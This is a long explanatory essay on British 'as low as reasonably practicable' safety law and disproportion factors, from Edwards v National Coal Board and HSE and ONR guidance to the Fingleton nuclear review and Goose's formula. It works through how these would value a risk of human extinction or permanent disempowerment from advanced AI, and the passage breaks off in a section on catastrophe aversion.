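# Disproportion factors when the harm is human extinction or permanent disempowerment

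## The balancing test behind a disproportion factor

British health and safety law generally requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, instead. Under either wording, the dutyholder (the organisation with the legal duty) must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The disproportion factor puts a number on "grossly": the ratio of cost to safety benefit above which the dutyholder may leave out a safeguard. Under British regulators' rules of thumb, it can rise to about ten for the most serious industrial hazards.

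The standard was developed for rockfalls, explosions and releases of radiation. Some researchers now want to apply it to advanced AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) presents ALARP as one way for AI companies to turn risk estimates into decisions about safeguards. The harms that worry people in that field include two that no mine or reactor could cause. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but have irreversibly lost control over their collective future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes much the same distinction, and adds that a severe disruption need not count as either if enough people survive and can restore what they lost. A survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered both in a single question about "human extinction or similarly permanent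 and severe disempowerment". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also treats disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, but acknowledges that a reader who is optimistic about the future the AI systems would create could consider it much less bad.

Whether any finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to harms like these depends on details of the test, which goes back to a death in a coal mine.

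### Edwards v National Coal Board

A hidden defect caused part of the side of a travelling road, an underground roadway in a colliery, to fall and kill a timberman. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who breached this duty was liable unless it proved that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by a legal advice organisation, more than half of the roads already had artificial supports, but the Board's officials had never considered whether they could support this one. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that the Board had not proved its defence.

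Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", and explained the computation the Board should have made. An owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, and is free of the duty only by showing "a gross disproportion between them – the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The burden of showing this lies on the dutyholder, who cannot meet it without having done the computation. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

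Neither remark settles whether "risk" covers the gravity of an injury as well as its likelihood. In a negligence case, Asquith had taken the view that the likelihood of an injury was relevant but its gravity was not. The House of Lords disagreed. One of its judges, in the text published as vLex's *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, could find neither authority nor "logical principle" for leaving gravity out. This correction is important for extinction because the argument for a limitless cost rests mostly on gravity.

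The legal authority for gross disproportion is weaker than its long use suggests. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, point out that the court in Edwards had too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice to apply the test it had just stated. In Marshall v Gotham (1954) the House of Lords considered another fatal rockfall in a mine, this time from a roof with a rare geological fault that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. None of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion". Lord Reid asked whether the precaution would have been unreasonable in all the circumstances. He weighed the rarity of the danger against it, along with the considerable expense, the incomplete protection and the false sense of security it would have given. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle liability by itself. In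 Baker v Quantum, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about hearing loss in factories, Lord Mance called the requirement of at least a "substantial disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. He did not need the point to decide the appeal, so it does not bind later courts.

Regulators have nevertheless kept the test. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, now classes its 2001 guidelines for inspectors as historical. But *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in October 2025, still cites Edwards and still excuses dutyholders from further risk reduction only when the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. If a court adopted Lord Mance's remark, the factor might be close to one. Arguments that rely on a very large factor would then lose their basis in British law, but arguments based on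 the size of the harm would still hold.

### The test as an inequality

Risk and sacrifice do not come in the same units, so analysts who want a numerical comparison convert both into money. The dutyholder may then refuse a measure only if

cost > disproportion factor × (probability reduction × harm × value per unit of harm).

The cost is what the dutyholder sacrifices to put the measure in place. In its guidance on ALARP judgements, HSE counts installation, operation, maintenance, lost productivity and temporary shutdowns, and subtracts whatever the dutyholder gains from the measure. HSE ignores the dutyholder's ability to pay, so a small firm cannot use a lack of money as a reason to omit the measure. The probability reduction is the amount by which the measure would lower the chance of the accident, and it may be much smaller than the chance itself. Where the harm is a number of deaths,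 multiplying that number by the probability reduction gives the expected deaths that the measure avoids.

The last term is usually the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of preventing one expected death, derived from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying. British guidance calls it the value of preventing a fatality. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is £2 million. This figure comes from small risks to individuals, so it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die, and it gives no direct evidence of what people would pay to avoid certain death or the death of everyone at once.

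Suppose a chemical plant has a 3 in 1,000 chance, over its remaining life, of an explosion that would kill 50 people, and a blast wall would cut this to 1 in 1,000. The wall reduces the probability by 0.002, which avoids 0.1 expected deaths. At £2 million per death avoided, the benefit is £200,000. With a disproportion factor of 5, the operator must spend up to £1 million on the wall. If the wall costs £600,000, three times its benefit, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator must still build it under the ALARP test. If it costs £1.5 million, the ratio is 7.5 and the operator may refuse.

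HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. The second example omits how much the spending lowers the probability of the explosion. At £2 million a life, 150 deaths come to £300 million, so even with a disproportion factor of ten, the £1 million is mandatory only if it lowers that probability by at least 1 in 3,000. The same omission is easy to make with extinction, because the size of the harm can distract from how much a measure reduces its probability.

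The size of the factor is a matter of judgement. HSE believes that it may rise with the risk, but has no formula for the increase and admits that no authoritative case law considers the question. One of its reasons for raising the factor is that society minds a single accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one person each. Another is that a larger factor makes some allowance for errors in the estimates. Both reasons are sensible for industrial accidents, but they mean that scale counts twice, once in the harm and again in the factor, and this double counting matters more as the harm grows.

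Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor, see no basis "in law or logic" for demanding gross disproportion. They suggest that an employer should owe compensation for omitting any measure that costs less per death avoided than the value of preventing a fatality. For a criminal conviction they would use about a third of that value, because a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These thresholds correspond to disproportion factors of one for compensation and about one third for a conviction. Their reason for the lower criminal threshold is hard to reconcile with their own statement that, once there is an exposure to risk, the employer has to prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

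Two qualifications apply to using the inequality for extinction. First, ONR regards the comparison as primarily qualitative and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as sufficient on its own. Second, some risks are excluded from the comparison. Lord Hope, in a 2008 case that the UK Supreme Court later quoted, said that the main British safety statute does not contemplate risks that are "trivial or fanciful", and HSE expects dutyholders to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. For a foreseeable but unlikely event such as an earthquake, HSE says that whether dutyholders should consider it depends on the consequences, which makes it harder to dismiss a remote catastrophe without weighing it.

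### Risks that regulators will not weigh

HSE also sorts risks into three bands by how high they are, using its tolerability of risk framework. It published the first version in February 1988 in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had conducted the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Regulators rule out risks in the top band, the intolerable region, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional circumstances. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if the dutyholder has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and are comparable to those most people run in crossing a road.

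The bands are separate from the legal duty. ONR notes that a dutyholder may have done everything reasonably practicable and still be left with a risk in the top band. A dutyholder whose risk is broadly acceptable can also break the law by omitting a cheap safeguard. ONR does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. If an ageing nuclear facility poses such a risk, ONR expects the operator to shut it down unless there is no safer alternative.

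### Three routes to "no finite cost"

The claim that no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to extinction is much stronger than the claim that a very large cost is justified. If the numbers on the right-hand side of the inequality are finite, the ceiling on cost is finite too. If the factor in the chemical plant example were raised to a million, the ceiling would be £200 billion, and the operator could still refuse a wall that cost £201 billion. The stronger claim requires either putting an infinite quantity into the inequality or deciding without the inequality, and there are three ways to do this.

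One approach is to let the disproportion factor grow without limit. Lord Justice Tucker's remark and HSE's sliding scale both point in this direction, since extinction is about as grave as a risk can be. But cost can carry less weight without carrying none. The factor could rise with every increase in harm and still level off at some maximum, and Edwards does not determine whether it does. If there were no maximum, the dutyholder could not refuse any effective safeguard because of its cost, even abandoning the activity, so the balancing test would become a ban. HSE has not gone that far. Its guidance accepts that, depending on the legal context, inspectors could not reject a design if the essence of the business was impossible without it.

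Another is to let the valued harm grow without limit while the factor stays ordinary. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) come close to this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, when they discuss safety cases, the structured arguments that developers use to show that a system is acceptably safe. If there were even a negligible chance that deploying a model would cause existential catastrophe or total disempowerment, they write, the severity term "would appear to be infinite, given the scale of the harm". They offer ALARP as the remedy, because it lets a developer deploy once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This remedy fails if the severity really is infinite, because any safeguard that lowered the probability at all would have an infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. Scale alone does not make the harm infinite, since the number of people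 alive and the value of a statistical life are both finite. An infinite harm needs a further premise, such as an unlimited number of future people or a refusal to put any price on the loss.

Economic models can put a finite value on avoiding extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for the whole of society would give up 87.5% of total consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the moment of an AI takeover. Multiplying that amount by any disproportion factor above about 1.14 gives a limit higher than everything society consumes, so in that model a safeguard could use up almost all of the world's consumption without being grossly disproportionate. A finite valuation may therefore be enough to show that no cost anyone could actually pay would be grossly disproportionate, which is a weaker claim than saying that no finite cost would be.

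The remaining route is to class the risk as intolerable, so that nobody weighs the cost of reducing it against the benefit, however large the cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar position from international law. It responds to writers who say that the certain benefits of AI outweigh its speculative dangers by relying on the precautionary principle, which allows regulation before the evidence of harm is conclusive. It also distinguishes cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. A regulator who follows that distinction uses cost to pick the cheapest way of reaching a safety goal, not to decide whether to pursue it. The weak point is the classification, because the top band is for high risks. Someone who thinks AI extinction sufficiently improbable can place it in a lower band, where regulators do weigh cost against benefit.

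A reader could accept one of these routes and reject the other two. The following cases test each route in turn, starting with the inquiry from which British regulators took the figure of ten.

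## Sizewell B and the factor of ten

The figure of ten comes from evidence that John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, gave to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s. He suggested a disproportion factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two if the risk was low and about ten if it was high. ONR repeats these numbers in its October 2025 guide and credits them to Locke. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE describes the same numbers as its own submission to the inquiry. It adds that its nuclear directorate used them as a starting point, and that its directorate for hazardous installations, such as chemical plants, used similar rules of thumb.

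On these numbers, preventing one expected death among the neighbours of a dangerous plant can justify more than three times as much spending as preventing one among its workers. Neither regulator explains why, but a likely reason is that workers accept some danger in return for their pay, while the neighbours get little in return. Nearly everyone who would die in a human extinction would be a bystander like these neighbours, so Locke's scale for the public is the relevant one.

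Evidence to a public inquiry does not bind a court, and neither ONR nor HSE has found definitive legal guidance on how large the disproportion factor should be. There is also no formula, so inspectors judge case by case, and the factor of ten has lasted about forty years as a rule of thumb.

Many safety decisions are made without the balancing test. HSE expects operators to start with established good practice, and sees a use for cost-benefit analysis mainly when that practice is missing or out of date, or when the situation is complex. ONR regards good practice as only a starting point when the hazard is novel. A new industry with few settled safety practices would therefore depend on the balancing test more than an ordinary chemical plant does.

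### The exploding chemical plant

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for inspectors who review operators' calculations, includes an example of a chemical plant with a lifetime of 25 years and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate this risk. For each kind of harm, it multiplies the number of people affected by the money value of the harm (at 2003 prices), the annual probability of an explosion and the 25 years.

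| Harm | People affected | Value per person | Benefit of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

At these values, the explosion would do about £37 million of harm. The chance of it happening during the 25 years is about 1 in 4,000, so removing the risk is worth £9,283. HSE says a factor of "more than 10 is unlikely" and multiplies by ten, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company has to justify using a smaller factor.

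HSE offers this as a coarse screen, without inflation or discounting, but £93,000 still seems low for a measure that would make it impossible for the plant to kill 20 people. It is also hard to reconcile with HSE's other example, in which spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. At the checklist's probability and value of life, preventing those 150 deaths would be worth about £50,000, and a factor of ten would raise the limit to only about £500,000.

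The checklist also contains a margin for error that can matter more than the disproportion factor. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the operator has already used the most cautious value, its cost-benefit ratio must exceed the disproportion factor by at least that uncertainty for HSE to accept it as compelling grounds for refusal. With a disproportion factor of ten and a threefold uncertainty, the operator would need a ratio of at least 30, so the limit for the chemical plant would rise from £93,000 to about £280,000. HSE sets no maximum for this margin. If experts disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of a thousand, and the operator had used a middling estimate, even a ratio of several thousand would not be compelling grounds for refusal.

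### Whether the factor follows probability or severity

Locke linked the factor to the level of risk, but "risk" can mean either the chance that a particular person dies or a measure that also reflects how many people die at once. HSE tells dutyholders to consider both the risk to individuals and the extent and severity of major accidents, and says the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit increases with both. In the HSE checklist, the factor depends on how large the consequences are and how often they occur.

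The severity of the explosion seems to be the main reason for the factor of ten in the example. The plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year, so a neighbour's annual chance of dying in an explosion can be no higher. Even that maximum is only ten times the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. HSE nevertheless starts from a disproportion factor of ten because, it says, the consequences would be high.

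The choice makes a large difference for extinction. Suppose some technology had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person would face the same annual risk as the chemical plant's closest neighbours. A factor that depended only on individual risk would be the same in both cases, and probably well below ten, but one that depended on severity would be at the top of the scale for extinction.

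In nuclear practice, the disproportion factor tends to depend more on the level of risk than on the severity of the harm. ONR assesses reactors using its Safety Assessment Principles, guidance for inspectors that includes nine numerical targets. Each target has an upper value, the Basic Safety Level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower value, the Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. The economist John Fingleton (2025) reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that people in the industry use a factor of ten for an installation at the upper value and one at the lower value. This is slightly more lenient than Locke's scale, which started at two for the public. Severity can still influence the factor through the targets, since some cover accidents that would affect many people.

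HSE drew the increase as a curve in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which apply to sites holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The curve covers the middle band of the tolerability of risk framework. The factor starts at one, because a lower factor would be a bias against safety, and rises as the risk approaches the intolerable limit. HSE wrote that "an upper value" of ten "has been suggested", without saying by whom, and admitted that the shape of the curve between one and ten was still unclear.

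The factor jumps at both ends of the curve, where the neighbouring bands begin. For broadly acceptable risks, HSE assumed a factor of zero if the operator followed good practice, though it still wanted operators to consider obvious and cheap measures. For intolerable risks, it described the factor as very high or infinite, but recognised that cost-benefit analysis does not apply there. A small disagreement about which band a risk belongs in can therefore matter more than a large one about the shape of the curve.

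In the same guidance, HSE moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. Research had questioned explicit formulas for doing this, so HSE told inspectors to prefer a measure based on expected deaths. On such a measure, an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years is as bad as one that kills one person every year. But HSE's general guidance treats one large accident as worse than several small ones with the same total death toll. HSE is therefore inconsistent on whether the factor should increase with the number of people who would die at once.

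HSE's documents are also inconsistent about whether ten is a maximum. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a companion to the COMAH guidance from HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, set the factor at "at least 10" at the boundary with unacceptable risk. The factor was at least one, and possibly at least two, near the broadly acceptable end, and a matter of professional judgement in between. HSE has withdrawn this document too, but it shows that inspectors of chemical plants once had instructions to treat ten as the minimum at the boundary with unacceptable risk. The claim that British regulators never go above ten is therefore too strong. The checklist, which HSE still publishes, calls a higher factor unlikely but does not exclude it.

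### The dispute over gross disproportion

A factor of ten makes sense only if the law demands gross disproportion. Lord Mance cast doubt on that in Baker v Quantum Clothing, where he thought that an employer had "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". The law firm Burges Salmon attributes this view to the Supreme Court as a whole, but the sentence it quotes contains the words "in my view", so it gives only one judge's opinion. Fingleton found that lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding. Those who say it is not have the better argument, since the outcome of the appeal did not depend on it. But a court that agreed with him in rejecting even "substantial disproportion" would have even more reason to reject "gross disproportion", which demands more.

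Fingleton led a taskforce that the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced in February 2025 to speed up the building of nuclear power stations and defence facilities. Its final report that November made 47 recommendations. The taskforce considered the case law on gross disproportion inconsistent and noted that regulators in other countries do not use the concept. It wanted the government to replace the test through secondary legislation, which ministers can make without a new Act of Parliament. A dutyholder would then have to do what was proportionate, considering the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the degree of harm and the number of people it might foreseeably affect, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, and any official policy guidance. It would also have to consider whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place.

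For very large harms, the considerations on this list conflict. The list would give the number of potential victims an explicit place in the law, which neither Edwards nor the statute does. But its final consideration would count against delaying a dangerous technology or not building it, which may be the most effective safeguard. The list gives no weights, so it does not settle what should happen when a desirable activity could kill everyone.

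The taskforce also wanted the government to direct regulators to treat any broadly acceptable risk as if it were already as low as reasonably practicable, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. Under that rule, someone who persuaded a regulator that a catastrophe was improbable enough could usually avoid the balancing test, which now applies even to small risks.

It is less clear how far the gross disproportion test is to blame for the cost of British reactors. One of Fingleton's cases is a Hitachi-GE reactor design that kept its spent fuel pool on the operating deck. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a limit at Sizewell B on how high operators may lift fuel, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One of the alternatives to this layout was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the challenge took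 considerable time and money. Fingleton describes the alternatives as grossly disproportionate, and if he is right, the existing test already excused the company from adopting them. The case is good evidence that inspectors and companies apply the test badly, but it does not show that the threshold is too high.

Fingleton also found that most assessments in the nuclear industry rely on qualitative arguments and that few use cost-benefit analysis for the cost side. If so, multiplying a benefit by ten can have led few companies to overspend. More seem to have added safety features because they expected arguing with the regulator to cost more.

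Critics of the review explain rigid regulation differently. Bampton, interviewed in the British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear*, attributes it to a shortage of experienced inspectors, who respond harshly to problems because they lack time to work through them with companies. The trade union Prospect, which represents inspectors, told Parliament that funding cuts had left them in "fire-fighting mode". A weaker legal test would do little about the shortage or the funding cuts. Fingleton partly agrees with the critics, since he also blames shortages of skilled staff, including at the companies.

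There is a similar disagreement about ONR's numerical targets. Defenders of the current approach say that the Basic Safety Objectives only mark the point at which inspectors should stop pressing for improvements, and that companies are not obliged to reach them. Fingleton replies that ONR describes them as reflecting modern standards, so companies and inspectors treat them as real targets. His best example is the objective for people living near a nuclear site, 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year, which is less than a hundredth of the average British person's annual dose from all sources. This example supports his claim that some targets are too strict, but it doesn't directly bear on whether the disproportion factor should be one or ten.

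Uncertainty is the better reason for keeping the factor above one. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical plants, HSE acknowledged that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by an order of magnitude or more. With a factor of one, an operator could refuse a safeguard that cost slightly more than its estimated benefit, even though the true benefit might be ten times the estimate. Under Fingleton's proposal, regulators would consider the level of risk, but the proposal has no equivalent allowance for errors in measuring it.

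### The reforms in late 2026

The Chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in November 2025. The UK government set out its plans the following March in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), but its position on gross disproportion is unclear. In the main text it promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the test will survive. In an annex it promises to clarify the definition of "proportionality", taking account of the taskforce's proposals, which would abolish the test. It also promises not to reduce the protection of workers and the public, a commitment that would be hard to reconcile with cutting the factor from ten to one.

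The main text states the present law the wrong way round. The government writes that employers must take a measure provided that its benefit is not grossly disproportionate to its cost. Read literally, this would excuse employers from the safeguards that achieve the most for the least money. This is presumably a slip, but it is an unfortunate one because the document promises clarity.

The government planned to consult on the legal definition by summer 2026 and to finish any changes by the end of the year. It also promised to convene an expert panel, which would state by June how the nuclear industry should interpret tolerable risk. The panel could not alter HSE's general framework or its numerical boundaries, so the rules for other industries would not change. ONR was to use the panel's findings when revising its Safety Assessment Principles.

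Separately, the UK government intends to legislate so that ONR can take account of national security, climate and economic growth. ONR currently believes it has no lawful authority to weigh national concerns such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on" in its decisions. If the law changes, it could weigh some of a hazardous activity's benefits to society as well as what a safeguard costs the dutyholder.

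The timetable has slipped. ONR consulted the public on its revised principles from 27 July to 18 September and plans to publish the final version in December 2026, according to an announcement reproduced in nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In September, ONR and the Environment Agency wrote to the Chancellor, John Healey, about their progress. ONR had by then revised its guidance on safety cases and begun to change how it assesses new reactor designs (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). But on 30 September, Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days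 late. That delay is consistent with the June deadline for the panel's statement, so ONR appears to have completed its consultation without the definitions it was supposed to build on.

### Applying a ceiling of ten to larger harms

Required spending can keep growing with the harm even if the factor is capped. If the explosion in HSE's checklist killed and injured a hundred times as many people, the benefit of preventing it would rise from £9,283 to about £928,000. With the factor still at ten, the company might have to spend up to £9.3 million.

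Anyone who says that extinction calls for a factor above ten therefore needs a reason other than the number of deaths, which the calculation has already counted. Uncertainty is a better reason, but an analyst can allow for it more openly by using cautious estimates of probability, as HSE recommends. Extinction may also be bad for reasons beyond the deaths of the people then alive, such as the loss of all later generations, but it would be clearer to include that loss in the harm than to hide it in a larger factor.

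The history of the number also gives little support to the claim that ten is the most that any harm could justify. Locke was advising on a nuclear power station, and HSE applied his numbers to chemical plants. Most of the country would survive even the worst accident at either, and could learn from it. No one in this line of guidance argued that the factor should stay at ten for a harm without survivors. HSE also tells inspectors to be cautious when calculations that discount costs and benefits over more than 50 years suggest that a measure is unnecessary, and most of what extinction would destroy lies more than 50 years ahead.

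Under the companion guidance for its hazardous installations directorate, HSE would invoke the precautionary principle if there was good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it was unlikely, and if the science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a particular measure. The good reason had to come from empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis. In such a case, an operator could not have relied on a factor of ten to refuse a safeguard.

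Where the arithmetic is usable, choosing between the taskforce's test and the old one changes the spending limit by at most a factor of about ten, which is a great deal of money to a company building a reactor. For extinction, two people who disagree about whether the annual probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 will reach limits that differ by a factor of a thousand under either test.

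## A chlorine plant's formula applied to eight billion deaths

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor, but one of its engineers, Goose (2006), proposed one in *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step* for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. He had until recently led the 25 HSE specialists who advised on safety reports from the most complex of these sites. He wrote in a personal capacity and claimed only to offer a method that practitioners could use, not "any underlying scientific truth". His preferred version sets no maximum, so it can be applied to a harm far larger than any he had in mind.

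### Goose's three scores

An assessor begins with a list of the accidents that could happen at a plant, with an annual frequency and a death toll for each. The list gives the average number of deaths per accident, the expected deaths per year and the death toll of the worst accident. The assessor then works out three scores:

- "How bad?" depends on the average number of deaths per accident.
- "How risky?" depends on the expected deaths per year.
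- "How variable?" depends on how many times larger the worst death toll is than the average.

The factor is the product of the three scores, plus 3.

On Goose's simplest scale, each score is 1, 2 or 3. "How bad?" rises to 2 at ten deaths per accident and to 3 at a hundred. "How risky?" rises to 2 at one expected death every 10,000 years and to 3 at one every 1,000 years. "How variable?" rises to 2 when the worst toll is ten times the average and to 3 when it is a hundred times. The factor therefore ranges from 4 to 30, but it jumps whenever a plant crosses one of these boundaries.

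To smooth out the jumps, Goose replaced the whole numbers with logarithms and removed the cap of 3. His preferred version is

factor = log₁₀(average deaths per accident) × log₁₀(100,000 × expected deaths per year) × log₁₀(worst toll ÷ average toll) + 3,

where any logarithm below 1 counts as 1. In an intermediate version, he multiplied each logarithm by four thirds. He preferred to leave this out because it produced more factors above ten, which HSE considers unlikely. All three versions have a minimum of 4, twice the figure that Locke suggested for low risks to the public, because Goose thought that the disproportion should be gross even when the risk is small.

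One of his examples is an installation with two 80-tonne chlorine tanks. It would have an accident about once every 380 years, killing an average of 2.52 people, but the worst accident would kill 4,515. "How bad?" is 1, since the logarithm of 2.52 is only 0.4. "How risky?" is 2.8 and "how variable?" is 3.3, so the factor is 1 × 2.8 × 3.3 + 3 = 12.2. The whole-number scale gives 1 × 3 × 3 + 3 = 12.

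The two scales sometimes differ more. For the tanks alone, without the pipes and tanker deliveries, Goose's preferred scale gives 10.3 and the whole-number scale gives 21. The tanks get a larger factor than the whole plant because their accidents kill about 20 people on average, which is above the boundary at ten. Goose considered the results of his preferred scale reasonable. They range from 4 to 12.2 across two plants and fifteen of their parts, and only two are above ten.

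### The formula at eight billion deaths

Goose did not apply his method to anything larger than a chemical site, so the extinction figures below are an extension of it, not his own results. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an event that kills all 8 billion people. The logarithm of 8 billion is 9.9. The expected deaths are 80 million a year, which gives a "how risky?" score of 12.9. Goose explained that when a hazard has a single outcome, the worst death toll is also the average, so "how variable?" takes its minimum value of 1. The factor is 9.9 × 12.9 × 1 + 3, or about 131.

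| Hazard | How bad? | How risky? | How variable? | Factor, preferred scale | Factor, whole-number scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine plant | 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 12.2 | 12 |
| Extinction, one in a million a year | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1 | 91 | 12 |
| Extinction, 1% a year | 9.9 | 12.9 | 1 | 131 | 12 |

On the preferred scale, making extinction ten times as likely adds only about ten to the factor. Even if extinction were certain within the year, the factor would be about 151. This is evidence against the idea that a factor without a maximum must turn the balancing test into a ban, because the factor can keep growing with the harm and still be finite for any finite number of deaths.

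The whole-number scale gives extinction the same disproportion factor as the chlorine plant, and a lower one than the plant's tanks. The scale was reasonable for comparing chemical sites, but it gives the same severity score to every hazard that kills more than a hundred people per accident.

The preferred scale is not reliable at this size either. Goose adjusted it so that the factors for ordinary chemical sites would mostly stay below ten, and extinction at 1% a year involves about ten billion times as many expected deaths as his chlorine plant. The scale also gives odd results when minor accidents are included. If the technology with a one in a million annual chance of causing extinction also has an accident every ten years that kills one person, expected deaths rise only from 8,000 a year to 8,000.1. But the average toll per accident falls from 8 billion to 80,000, so "how variable?"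 rises from 1 to 5, and the factor rises from 91 to about 221. A dutyholder could therefore more than halve its factor, without making anyone safer, by assessing the minor accidents separately.

### The checklist's sum for the same harm

The method in HSE's checklist, which the previous section applied to a chemical plant explosion, is easier to extend to human extinction. At HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 a life, a measure that lowers the probability of eight billion deaths by one in a million is worth about £10.7 billion. With a disproportion factor of ten, the dutyholder might have to spend up to £107 billion. If the measure lowers the probability by one in a thousand, the limit is £107 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

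The official value of a life has risen since 2003. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, report the Department for Transport's published figure for 2010 as £1,653,687 in 2009 prices. With that value, the two limits become £132 billion and £132 trillion. The department raises the figure every year in line with inflation and real income per head, but the limits rise only in proportion. A value of £3 million would give £240 billion and £240 trillion.

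All these sums apply a British value to everyone on Earth. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) offers some support for this, because it tells departments to use the national average even when the people at risk are poorer, on the grounds that life has the same worth for everyone. But that guidance concerns differences within Britain. Most people in the world are poorer than the average Briton and could not pay as much for their own safety, so using the British value worldwide is an ethical choice, not a measure of what people would pay. The sums also value each unit of risk equally, an assumption that fails when the risk is large.

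For a small reduction in risk, the choice of factor can determine whether a safeguard is compulsory. Suppose a safeguard costs £500 billion and removes a one in a million chance of extinction in the coming year. At the 2003 value of a life, a factor of ten sets the spending limit at £107 billion, so the dutyholder may refuse. Goose's factor of 91 sets it at about £975 billion, so the dutyholder must pay. If the same safeguard cost £2 trillion, it would be grossly disproportionate under both factors.

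The disproportion factor hardly matters when the reduction in risk is large. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a hundred would be worth £107 trillion even without the factor.

### Counting severity twice

The results of these sums depend almost entirely on the number of deaths. Suppose two events each have a one in a million chance of happening in a year, and one would kill 8,000 people and the other 8 billion. The benefit of preventing the second is exactly a million times as large. Goose's factor also rises, from 14 to 91, because it counts severity again, so the spending limit becomes more than six million times as large.

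Goose's method counts the number of deaths twice, because the answers to "How bad?" and "How risky?" both depend on it. He said that he intended this double counting. An assessor who multiplies the resulting factor by a benefit that also depends on the number of deaths counts that number three times.

Yet Goose also warned assessors against biasing the calculation towards safety more than once, particularly when they put a value on the harm. This can easily happen under HSE's own guidance. HSE doubles the value of a life when the death would be from cancer. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE suggested that assessors might increase the factor if hospital patients, or many children or elderly people, were nearby, because these groups are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable. A good estimate of the death toll would already reflect the difficulty of evacuation and the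 greater vulnerability.

Several modest allowances can multiply into a very large one. Suppose an assessor, to be cautious, uses a probability of extinction ten times higher than the best estimate, then doubles the value of a life because extinction is especially dreadful. A disproportion factor of 91 would then raise the limit on spending to 1,820 times the best estimate of the benefit. Each step might be defensible, but someone who saw only the factor of 91 would badly underestimate how far the calculation favoured safety.

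HSE has a possible answer to the charge of double counting. Its principles for cost-benefit analysis say that the factor may rise with the severity of an accident "for a given benefit". So if two safeguards prevent the same expected number of deaths, the law could require more spending on the one that prevents the larger accident. This would not be double counting if it were worse for people to die together than for the same number to die separately, so the case for a larger factor depends on whether that is true.

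### Aversion to many deaths in one event

Economists call this attitude catastrophe aversion. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define it as preferring the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out when two risks have the same expected number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse person would rather have 200 people die for certain than accept a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths.

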